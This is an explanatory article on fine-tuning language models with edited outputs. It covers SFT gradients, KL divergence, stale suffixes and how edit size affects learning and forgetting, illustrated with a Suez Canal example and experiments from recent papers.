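# Training Language Models on Edited Outputs: Distribution Shift, Over-Sharpening and the Limits of What Edits Teach

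## What editing outputs before training means and why it is done

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers who want to change how a model behaves often collect its completions, which are the texts it writes in answer to prompts. They discard some, correct or rewrite others, and train a model on the result. An edited target is a completion that a person, a program or a model has changed before training. The practice goes back at least to 2022, and developers of large models still rely on it in 2026. Its effects depend on how a model assigns probabilities to text and how training changes those probabilities.

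### Tokens, probabilities and the training loss

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole completion $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

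$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and why it mattered, and the model writes a 200-token answer that is good except for one clause. Right after the opening date, November 1869, the model writes "British engineers having dug the whole channel in four years". The work took a decade, and a Frenchman, Ferdinand de Lesseps, led it. An editor replaces the clause with "after a decade of work under Ferdinand de Lesseps". The edit size is the number of tokens that differ between the original completion and the edited target. If each clause is ten tokens long, with 90 tokens before it and 100 after it, the edit size is 10.

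The usual way to train on the corrected answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target completions token by token. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the standard objective, the negative log-probability of each target given its prompt, summed over the dataset. For a single target it comes to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

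Developers commonly count only the tokens of the answer in this sum; the prompt supplies context and adds no loss of its own.

Each term is the surprisal of one token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, measured in nats. If the model gives "British" a probability of 0.5 at the start of the faulty clause, the surprisal of that token is 0.7 nats. If it gives "after", the first word of the correction, a probability of only 0.02, the surprisal is 3.9 nats. The model is unlikely to write text with high surprisal, and an editor's words often have higher surprisal than the words they replace.

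SFT also treats the target as the only right answer. "Once a French company had finished ten years of digging" would have repaired the sentence equally well, but the loss doesn't reward it. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) calls the target "one-hot" (all the probability is on one token at each position) and says that training on it suppresses valid continuations the model would otherwise have allowed.

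### KL divergence, on-policy and off-policy data

To say how far an editor's text lies from a model's, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when the two are equal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\, \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

Suppose editors of the canal answer name Lesseps 90% of the time and leave the builder out 10% of the time, while the model does each half the time. With the editors as $q$ and the model as $p$, the divergence is 0.368 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters.

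Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* derives the link to SFT. The average loss on targets drawn from $q$ equals the entropy of $q$, a measure of how varied the targets are, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. In the canal case that is 0.325 plus 0.368, or 0.693 nats. Training cannot change the entropy of the editors' choices, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence. This direction of the divergence is called forward KL. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to something the editors write, so training pushes the model to give some probability to everything they wrote. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and instead penalises the model for putting probability on text that is unlikely under the reference distribution.

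On-policy data are samples from the current model. Off-policy data come from any other source, including edited text and samples from an earlier version of the same model. Even unedited samples become off-policy once training begins, because every update changes the model slightly. Lambert points to a practical drawback of off-policy text, which arises because a model in use continues from its own output. One poor token early on can lead it into text unlike anything in its training data.

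On-policy text has the opposite limitation. If developers train a model on its own fresh samples, unfiltered and unedited, the gradient of the SFT loss averages to zero because the samples that raise a token's probability cancel out those that lower it. Any improvement has to come from selecting which samples to keep, or from changing the text or the prompt.

### Four operations and what each one changes

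Filtering means keeping some sampled completions for training and discarding the rest, without changing their text. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 outputs per prompt and used a reward model, a model trained to score completions, to pick the best, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For the canal question, a filter would draw a couple of dozen answers and drop each one that misstates who dug the canal. The model generated every token that remains, so filtering changes only how often each answer appears and cannot add an answer that the model never samples.

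The editor of the canal answer corrected a span, keeping 190 of the 200 tokens and replacing the other ten with a clause the model did not write. The last hundred tokens are the same as before, but their probabilities can change because each token's probability depends on everything before it, which now includes the new clause.

Rewriting a whole completion may change most of the words while keeping the content. An editor, or a second model told to fix the mistake and tidy the prose, could easily alter 150 tokens to repair ten. Edit size measures only how many tokens change, so rewording the whole completion without changing its substance counts as a very large edit.

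The remaining operation edits the prompt rather than the completion. A developer adds an instruction or some information to the prompt, samples a completion, deletes the addition, and trains the model to give that completion to the original prompt. Researchers call this context distillation; *SIEVE* (2026) credits its version to work by Snell and colleagues. For the canal question, the addition $c$ might be an encyclopaedia paragraph on Lesseps. The developer samples $y$ from $p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ and then trains the model to raise $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The model wrote all 200 tokens, but in response to a different prompt, so they are still off-policy for the question users will ask.

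Text produced this way tends to be closer to what the model would normally write than an expert's text is. This was one reason *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used it to train a model to grade completions as an expert would. The researchers put the expert's feedback into the prompt, sampled new gradings, dropped those that mentioned the feedback, and trained on the rest. They dropped those gradings because a phrase such as "as the feedback notes" makes no sense once the feedback is removed from the prompt. The method recovered roughly 80% of the performance gap, about as much as training on the same amount of the expert's full gradings. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) likewise added instructions at sampling time and removed them before training Anthropic's Claude models.

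### Why developers edit

One reason to edit outputs before training is to correct a mistake at a known place. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, but when the attempt is long, the score is a poor guide to where the mistakes are. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a 2026 coding model, gives the example of an attempt with hundreds of tool calls in which the model once calls a tool that does not exist. The model recovers, and the mistake barely affects the final score. Cursor's developers therefore insert a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and train the model without the hint to match the token probabilities it produces with the hint. This is context distillation applied to a single turn, with probabilities instead of sampled text as the target. Training on a corrected span is appealing for the same reason,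 because the correction shows exactly where the mistake was and what should have been there.

Editing can also produce training examples of behaviour that a model rarely samples. If an acceptable answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a filter needs about 10,000 samples for every example it keeps, while an editor needs one. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports a milder form of this problem with code. The developers used an earlier version of the model to score each sample for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. The developers then revised responses to the hardest problems until the responses passed, and performance recovered. Although this result comes from 2024 models, the cause is general, because strict filtering affects which questions remain in the training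 data as well as which answers.

Cost is another reason to have models do the editing. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while one from a model costs less than a cent. His figures are for judging completions, not rewriting them, but the gap is so wide that it probably applies to rewriting too. Cheap data is not always useful, however. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on data it had generated itself did not help and could even make it worse. The developers therefore ran the generated programs through a parser, a style checker and unit tests, and sent failures back to the model with the error messages for revision. The tests supplied information that the model's own samples lacked, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after revision.

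### The practice from 2022 to 2026

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a model edit its own answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When one prompt requested help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to have the model criticise its answer against a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and a second instruction to have it rewrite the answer accordingly. In the rewrite, the model called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it, keeping almost none of the original wording.

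The team repeated the cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 730,000 revisions, and ran SFT on all of them. They mixed in unedited answers to ordinary requests to preserve helpfulness. Their stated aim was to shift the model's distribution of responses easily, so that the later reinforcement learning would need less exploration. A model trained on human preferences scored successive revisions higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. These results come from 2022 models, but Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic still has Claude critique and revise its own responses during training.

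For Llama 3 in 2024, human annotators did part of the editing. They compared responses from two different models, chose the better one, and then either improved it by hand or told the model how to improve it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. A model can be trained to imitate the edited text, or it can be trained on preference pairs, in which it sees two completions to one prompt with one marked as better.

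DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, combined filtering with rewriting. An earlier model, R1-Zero, had learned to solve mathematics and coding problems by reinforcement learning alone, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers sampled several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The developers mainly wanted to improve the user's experience. They conceded that the raw reasoning might have potential beyond what human habits of thought would suggest, which is a reason to edit it cautiously. Later, they collected about 600,000 reasoning samples by filtering.

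A more recent example comes from *Motif 3* (August 2026), the technical report on a model with about 314 billion parameters. The developers trained a preliminary model and found the decisions where its failed attempts at multi-step tasks tended to go wrong. They then generated related cases and obtained corrected actions or continuations given the full preceding context. They added these corrections to the SFT data alongside complete task records.

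Motif's developers used the preliminary model only to build the data, then started again from the pretrained checkpoint to train the final model. Anthropic in 2022 and DeepSeek-AI in 2025 also trained a different model from the one whose samples they had edited. So "its own completions" is often imprecise. Even the unedited words may be off-policy for the model trained on them, and an effect that seems to come from the edit may come partly from the change of model.

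The canal answer avoids that complication because the model being trained also wrote it. Three questions remain about an edit that puts ten new tokens in a 200-token answer. What does the edit disturb beyond the clause it replaces? Which of the model's habits does it leave in place, given that the model wrote the other 190 tokens? And does it teach the model only a fact about one canal, or to be more careful with facts in general?

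## What an edit does to the training signal, token by token

When a model trains on its own unedited samples, their effects cancel out on average. A short derivation shows exactly how much an edit upsets this balance.

### Why unedited samples cancel out

The softmax function computes the model's token probabilities from scores called logits, written $z$:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

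For a target token $k$ the loss is $-\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its slope with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = k]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves against the slope. It therefore pushes the target's logit up by $1 - p_k$ and every other logit down by that token's own probability, all multiplied by the learning rate. As the target, "British", at a probability of 0.5, would get a push of 0.5, and "after", at 0.02, would get 0.98.

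If the targets vary and token $v$ is the target a fraction $q_v$ of the time, the average push on its logit is $q_v - p_v$. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this one-token task as the simplest case of its theory. When the model's own samples are the targets, $q$ equals $p$, so the average push on each logit is zero. For example, half of the samples have "British" at this point and push its logit up by 0.5, while the other half push it down by 0.5. The logit for "After" is pushed up by 0.98 in 2% of samples and down by 0.02 in the other 98%.

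The same holds for whole completions and for every parameter of the model. If $y$ is a sample from the model itself, the average gradient of its log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

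The probabilities of all possible completions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the sum has no slope.

Reinforcement learning relies on this fact. Its gradient has the same form, except that each sampled completion counts in proportion to its reward. Researchers routinely subtract a constant from all the rewards to reduce noise. As *iGRPO* (2026) notes in its derivation, this leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the constant multiplies a quantity that averages to zero. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients. The comparison shows that SFT on a model's own unedited completions amounts to reinforcement learning in which every completion gets a reward of 1, so nothing in the data favours one completion over another.

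The identity holds only if the samples come from the model's full distribution at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so values below 1 favour likely tokens and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Many developers also truncate the distribution so that unlikely tokens are never sampled. If truncation removes a tail of tokens that holds 5% of the probability, those tokens never appear as targets, so training lowers their probability in every example, with nothing to offset the decrease.

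In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using a changed temperature and truncation, and ran SFT on all the solutions without checking whether they were correct. One model with 30 billion parameters improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on a coding benchmark. Changing only the temperature at which they tested the original model moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%. Their explanation is that some positions in code allow only one token while others allow several approaches, and that the training removes the tail of unlikely tokens at the first kind while keeping the options open at the second. So a model's own samples can carry a strong training signal, but the signal comes from the sampling settings.

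The balance also holds only at the start. Once updates have moved the model's distribution from $p^{\text{old}}$ to $p^{\text{new}}$, the average push from the old samples is $p^{\text{old}} - p^{\text{new}}$, which points back towards the starting model. Unedited text in a training set therefore has no average effect at first but later resists changes to the model.

### How an edit breaks the balance

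Suppose an editor replaces "British" with "after" whenever it appears at this point in the canal answer, and leaves every other continuation alone. "After" is now the target in 52% of the examples, "British" in none, and every other token as often as before. With the data in these proportions, the average push at this position is +0.5 on "after", −0.5 on "British" and zero on all other tokens, which is exactly the editor's change.

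Developers often keep only the answers they corrected. Every example then has "after" as its target, so the push is 0.98 on "after", −0.5 on "British" and −0.48 on the remaining tokens together. Tokens that open other good clauses are pushed down too, because the answers that contained them are missing from the data. Nothing in the SFT data marks "British" as the mistake, and SFT lowers it more than the other tokens only because it started out more likely. Losses that also push the rejected text down directly do use the fact that it was rejected, though *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a side effect in which probability concentrates on tokens that were already likely.

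All this concerns logits at a single position, but training changes parameters, and every position in every text shares them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a formula by Ren and Sutherland for how one small step of training on a prompt $x$ with target $y$ changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

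Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the slope derived above, $p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$ for each token. $K$ measures how much a parameter change that affects the logits for $x$ also affects those for $x'$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. A correction about Suez will probably shift answers about the Panama Canal more than answers about pasta, since the model is likely to process the two canal questions more similarly. The formula describes one step on one token, and the effects of all the tokens in a long completion add up.

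The whole canal answer can now go into the loss. Six of the ten replacement tokens are surprising to the model, at an average of 7 nats each ("after", at 3.9, is among the milder ones). The other four follow easily from their neighbours, as "de" follows "Ferdinand". Say that those four and the 190 original tokens average 0.4 nats. Then

$$194 \times 0.4 + 6 \times 7 = 77.6 + 42 = 119.6 \text{ nats}$$

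and 3% of the tokens carry 35% of the loss.

However, the six surprising tokens' share of the loss overstates their share of the push, because surprisal has no upper limit, while the push on a target's logit can never exceed 1. A token at 0.4 nats has a probability of 0.67 and gets a push of 0.33, while a token at 7 nats gets 0.999. Together, the 194 easy tokens receive a push of about 64 and the six surprising ones about 6, which is less than a tenth of the total. But across thousands of samples, the pushes on tokens the model chose for itself largely cancel, while those on the editor's tokens point the same way each time and stay close to full strength until the model has learned them.

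Even that may not be enough in a long text. At the same surprisals, a two-token correction in 7,000 tokens of reasoning would contribute 14 nats out of about 2,813, or half a percent.

### Prefix, span and suffix

An edited completion has three parts: a prefix the model generated leading up to its mistake, a span the editor wrote to replace the mistake, and a suffix the model generated conditioned on the original mistake.

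Training on the prefix can make the model more likely to open answers in ways that lead to errors, even though every token in the prefix is the model's own and, if the editor has marked the first error, every statement in it is true. This happens because developers choose to edit the answers that went wrong. Suppose the model opens half its canal answers with the engineering and half with the politics, and errors follow 80% of the engineering openings and 20% of the political ones. Then 80% of the answers that need an edit open with the engineering, and training on their prefixes gives that opening an average push of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. That increase is acceptable only if the model also learns the correction that follows.

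The edited span contains the new information, and the model learns it as a clause to write after these particular 90 tokens. When a different context calls for the name of the canal's builder, the edit helps only to the extent that the term $K$ carries the update over to that context. The model also learns the editor's wording. If the editor prefers "under" to "led by", the edit trains the model on that preference almost as strongly as on the name Lesseps, provided the model had given both words low probability.

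The suffix is the part most likely to cause unnoticed trouble. Suppose a later sentence of the canal answer begins "Those four years of digging", which followed naturally from the original clause about four years of work. The edit changes "four years" to "a decade" in that clause, but SFT still trains the model to write "four" in the later sentence. The assumption that the suffix averages 0.4 nats then fails too, because the edit has made the stale words surprising.

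This happens even when the suffix doesn't openly contradict the edit. The model drew each suffix token from its distribution after the original clause, $p(\cdot \mid \text{original})$, but SFT raises that token's probability after the edited clause. The average push is $p(\cdot \mid \text{original}) - p(\cdot \mid \text{edited})$, which is zero only where the edit doesn't change the model's next-token distribution. Training on the old suffix therefore teaches the model to continue from a correction as it would have continued from the mistake. An editor can avoid this by deleting the suffix, leaving it out of the loss, or letting the model write a new one.

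### Corrections a model proposes to its own reasoning

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested these choices on mathematics in *InT*, short for intervention training. An intervention is a single corrected step in a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on problems it had failed to solve in dozens of attempts.

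The model corrects its own failed trace. The researchers give it the problem, a reference solution and the trace, and ask it to check the trace step by step for the first critical error, which must be a factual or logical mistake that the model never corrects later in the trace. The model then writes one replacement step in the voice of the original. The step must not give away the final answer, and the researchers discard any that does. In one example, the model had claimed that a sequence of integers with finitely many distinct blocks of 2,025 terms must eventually repeat. In the replacement step, it suggested looking at sequences of only 0s and 1s, some of which never settle into a repeating pattern.

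Before any training, the researchers tested whether such replacement steps help. They took 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each and had it continue from different points in its own traces, 32 times per problem. Continuing after the original wrong step succeeded in 0.07% of attempts and solved 29 problems at least once. Cutting the wrong step and continuing from the prefix did no better, at 0.07% and 31 problems. Continuing after the replacement step raised success to 1.56% and 80 problems. When the model had to propose corrections without the reference solution, it succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts and solved 47 problems. Most of the useful information came from the reference solution, which the model fitted to its own reasoning.

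They then compared several ways of using the corrections in SFT. The filter in the table below keeps a correction only if at least one of 32 continuations from it reached the right answer.

| What the model trained on | Problems solved at least once, of 235 | Attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and correction, with filter | 202 | 7.71% |
| Prefix and correction, no filter | 196 | 5.06% |
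| Correction without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, correction and suffix | 111 | 2.31% |

Training on the prefix as well as the correction turned out to help. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model trained on the correction alone may generate other prefixes, with other errors, where the correction is irrelevant. The benefit evidently outweighed the risk of steering the model towards places where it fails. That risk was probably modest here, because more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step, so a typical prefix contained many sound steps.

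In this experiment, the model sampled a new suffix after the correction, replacing the old text that followed the mistake. The new suffix led to the right answer, yet including it still cut the number of solved problems almost by half. Incoherence can't explain the drop, because the new suffix followed from the correction. The researchers attribute it to copying one complete solution, which narrows what the model will try. Dilution may also have contributed. Corrections usually ran to fewer than 200 tokens and complete traces to nearly 7,000, so a full suffix leaves the correction with a small share of the loss. An old suffix would have both drawbacks and would also fail to follow from the correction, but the experiment did not test that case.

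The 235 problems also appear to come from an early version of the project, in which a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the corrections for a smaller model. The ranking may not hold exactly for corrections that a model proposes for itself.

After SFT, the researchers ran reinforcement learning and tested the result on 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench. The original model scored 11.7%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 23.5%, and training on single-step corrections first raised it to 25.6%, a small lead on so few problems. The corrections had a clearer lead over larger edits. When the model used the same kind of reference solution to rewrite its whole attempt, the final score was 15.5%, and SFT directly on the reference solutions left it at 11.6%. The text with single-step corrections also had the lowest average surprisal under the original model, followed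 by the full rewrites and then the reference solutions. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that lower surprisal caused the better scores.

### Edits of one or two tokens

A correction can be much smaller than a reasoning step if the model's behavior needs only a slight change. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wanted models to follow instructions about how they reason, such as thinking in Chinese, using only capital letters or staying within a word limit. Their main model, Qwen3-32B, complied 13% of the time.

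The procedure starts from a trace the model has just written. An editor, either a script or OpenAI's GPT-5 depending on the instruction, finds the first violation and proposes a minimal replacement. The first token that differs from the original becomes the corrected span. A program then checks which token the model would write next. If it matches the original trace, the correction hasn't yet changed the model's course, so the program extends the span by one token and checks again. It stops when the model's next token differs from the original. The average span is less than two tokens long.

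The model continues from the edited text, and the editor looks for the next violation. In one example, the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English. The model starts reasoning in English, so the editor supplies the first Chinese text, and after a few rounds the model continues in Chinese on its own. It then gives the final answer in Chinese too, and the editor corrects this with one more edit. The cycle runs for up to ten rounds, and the researchers discard traces that still violate the instruction.

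The model wrote each continuation after seeing the correction before it, so the resulting trace has no stale suffix. The loss trains the model to imitate only the corrected spans. On the model's own continuations, a second term with equal weight penalises KL divergence from the original model. This term deliberately keeps the model close to the original where nobody asked for a change, which unedited tokens do incidentally in ordinary SFT.

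The researchers built the edits in two ways. The offline version collected traces from the original model once and trained on that fixed set. The online version kept sampling from the model as it trained, so the edits always addressed its current mistakes. For comparison, they ran SFT on every token of the offline traces, SFT on complete traces by GPT-5, and reinforcement learning that rewarded a whole trace for following the instruction. The table gives the percentage of traces that followed the instruction. Its last column gives accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems with no such instruction.

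| Training | Trained instructions | Same instructions, new kinds of prompt | New instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on whole edited traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's traces | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows use the same traces, corrections included, but score 40% and 87% on the trained instructions. The main difference is which tokens count as targets. Whole-trace SFT trains on a couple of corrected tokens alongside thousands of the model's own, which on average have no effect at first and then pull the model back to its original behaviour. Yakovleva and colleagues likewise describe the model's own tokens as a kind of regulariser, meaning anything in the loss that limits change. The offline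 version also had the KL term, which whole-trace SFT lacked, but it still reached 85% without that term.

Online edits beat offline edits on the instructions used in training, including on a second model, where they won by 96% to 79%. They did much worse than offline edits on new instructions, such as one to set out two approaches and choose between them. The researchers suggest a plausible but untested explanation, which is that once the model stops making its most common mistakes, online editing concentrates on the remaining violations of the six training instructions, while the offline set keeps the original, broader mix of failures. The offline advantage also depends on the KL term, without which the score on new instructions drops from 68% to 30%. But both versions used the KL term, so it can't explain the gap between them.

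Rules about capital letters or commas take no insight to follow, and compliance is easy to check. A further experiment with online edits tried a task closer to judgement. The model had to draft a response, review the draft against a requirement in the prompt, and revise it if the review found a fault. The editor corrected the content of the reviews as well as their layout. The model never completed this procedure before training, but followed it in 92% of responses afterwards. For the kinds of requirement it had trained on, with one per prompt, the share met rose from 85% to 96%. For other kinds, the share fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. The model flagged and revised only 18% of 631 faulty first drafts, so the edits had taught it to carry out a review far more reliably than to notice faults.

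### Wrong numbers and broken order

An editor with limited time might correct a local error but leave the surrounding text slightly disjointed, or keep the text coherent but leave the error. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on which does more harm, although its models are now old. The researchers damaged 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on each damaged set. The solutions came from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, so every token was off-policy, including those the researchers left unchanged.

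The untrained model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, and training on intact solutions raised that to 66.3%. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer gave 63.1%. Replacing 70% of all digits with random ones, which produces statements like "1+1=3", still gave 62.0%. Disrupting the order of the reasoning lowered the average more. When the researchers shuffled all the steps within each solution, the average fell to 56.1%, erasing the benefit of training. Deleting all the steps and keeping only the final write-up gave 49.5%. Replacing the steps with others from unrelated solutions gave 44.5%, well below the untrained model, even though each inserted step was coherent and came from a correct solution.

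The trained models showed the faults one would expect from imitating text that doesn't follow from what precedes it. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on inserted steps wrote "Case 2" with no "Case 1" and referred back to approaches they had never tried. The phrase "those four years of digging" after a clause about a decade is a small example of the same fault.

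The contrast is not entirely clean, though, because the average fell to 2.7%, the worst result of all, when the researchers corrupted every digit. The formula for the average push suggests why. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so at 70% corruption the right digit still appears about 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, and the average push still favours the right digit. At 100%, all ten digits are equally common, so the targets contain no information about arithmetic. Random errors partly cancel as long as the truth remains the most frequent target, but a model's own mistakes are rarely random. If half of the canal answers credit British engineers and nobody corrects them, training reinforces the same false claim each time.

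The amount of disorder also matters. With a third of the steps shuffled, the average was 62.3%, and with a third replaced by unrelated ones, it was 63.7%, no worse than the sets with wrong answers or corrupted digits. A single correction that keeps its old suffix creates only one break in the text, which is far milder than either. One such example probably does little harm, but a pipeline that corrects thousands of answers and keeps every old suffix trains the model on the same kind of break thousands of times. The canal answer can be fixed by having the model regenerate the last hundred tokens or by leaving them out of the loss.

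## How the size of an edit affects what the model forgets

If an editor replaces ten tokens of the canal answer, the model still trains mostly on its own writing, whereas a full rewrite trains it on text it would hardly ever produce. Training on the full rewrite may teach the task less well, because the model has to continue from its own words when it is used. It may also damage abilities the model already had. Research on imitation learning explains the first problem fairly well. The evidence on the second comes mostly from experiments, which don't support a simple rule that bigger edits do more harm.

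### Compounding error

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a program to imitate an expert. Developers record what the expert did in each situation and train the program to do the same. SFT on an editor's text is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions. The data contain only situations the expert reached, so the program never learns what to do after its own mistakes.

Suppose a model writes a wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ at each position, as long as the text so far resembles its training data. After one error the text no longer does, and in the worst case every later token is wrong too. An error at position $t$ of $T$ then costs $T - t + 1$ tokens, so the expected number of wrong tokens is at most

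$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a 200-token answer could contain 20 wrong tokens on average, and a 400-token answer could contain 80. A model that recovered immediately from each error would average 0.2 and 0.4 wrong tokens. The loss grows with the square of the answer's length in the worst case, and linearly if the model recovers immediately.

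Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts for itself, an expert labels the right action in every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those labels before acting again. It therefore practises recovering from its own mistakes, and the bound on its loss grows only linearly with length. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, point out that DAgger is impractical for language models because it would need a call to the expert at every mistake while the model is writing. In their method, an editor instead corrects the finished attempt once. The text before the first correction is then a context the model reaches by itself, but everything after that correction follows words the model didn't write.

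Their analysis bounds the cost of this compromise. Let $H$ be the maximum length in tokens, with each token earning a reward between 0 and 1. Regret is the gap between the best possible expected total, $J^\star$, and the total $J(\pi_i)$ that the model earns at the start of training round $i$. After $M$ rounds, the best of these models satisfies

$$\min_{i \le M}\left[J^\star - J(\pi_i)\right] \;\le\; H\,\Delta_{\max}\,(\varepsilon + \gamma_M) + \eta\, m\, H$$

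In the first term, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest penalty for one bad token, $\varepsilon$ is now the rate at which even the best available model would fail to match the editor's tokens, and $\gamma_M$ is the extra error from imperfect training. In the second term, $m$ is the average edit size. Edit size is measured after padding the shorter text to the length of the longer, and it counts insertions and deletions separately, so replacing ten tokens with ten others is an edit of size 20.

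The constant $\eta$ comes from a smoothness assumption. If two contexts differ by $e$ inserted or deleted tokens, the model's expected next-token loss differs by at most $\eta e$ between them. With $H = 200$, the canal correction contributes at most $4{,}000\,\eta$ to the bound, while replacing all 200 tokens contributes $80{,}000\,\eta$. The bound therefore grows linearly with length for an edit of fixed size, as it does for DAgger, and quadratically for a complete rewrite, as it does for behaviour cloning.

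The assumption is strong because changing a single digit can ruin every later line of a calculation, and $\eta$ has to be large enough to cover such cases. The total reward can't exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only if $\eta m$ is below 1, but the paper gives no measurement of $\eta$. The proof covers SFT on the corrected text but not the loss used in the paper's experiments. It also covers performance only on the trained task, so experiments are needed to show whether large edits make a model forget.

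### Three sizes of edit

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the effect of edit size using Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled 16 answers to each of 7,473 training problems and kept the 122 problems that the model got wrong every time. During training, the model attempted these problems again, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 corrected its failed attempts. A program discarded any correction without the right final answer.

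The researchers trained three models, each on edits of a different size. For the first, the editor made the smallest change that fixed the answer. For the other two, it made progressively larger rewrites of the same kind of attempt. A fourth model was trained on the dataset's own reference solutions, which are not based on the attempt. Every target was correct, and all other settings were the same. The loss raised the probability of the inserted text relative to the deleted text and added SFT on any answers the model got right without editing.

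The table shows averages over three training runs. The last column shows retention, measured as accuracy on 200 other GSM8K problems, where the untrained model scored about 95.5%.

| Training target | Tokens deleted | Tokens inserted | Accuracy on the hard problems | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | 116 | 160 | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| Larger rewrite | 572 | 308 | 30.1% | 84.7% |
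| Largest rewrite | 702 | 359 | 25.4% | 80.7% |
| Reference solution | 841 | 85 | 48.9% | 74.4% |

Among the three sizes of edit, larger ones taught the hard problems much less well, and the difference is much larger than the noise. The evidence on retention is weaker. Both rewrites have standard errors of nearly 7 points, so the gap between 91.6% and 80.7% is about one and a half standard errors. The drop to 74.4% for reference solutions is more than seven standard errors.

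"Forgetting" also has a narrow meaning here, because the other problems come from the same benchmark. A model that loses 11 points on them has become worse at school mathematics, the subject it was trained on. We can't infer from this result whether its French or programming changed.

Besides being smaller, the minimal edits added more text than they removed, while the rewrites did the opposite. With this loss, a larger deletion lowers the probability of more of the model's own writing, an effect that ordinary SFT doesn't have.

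### Why the reference solutions don't fit

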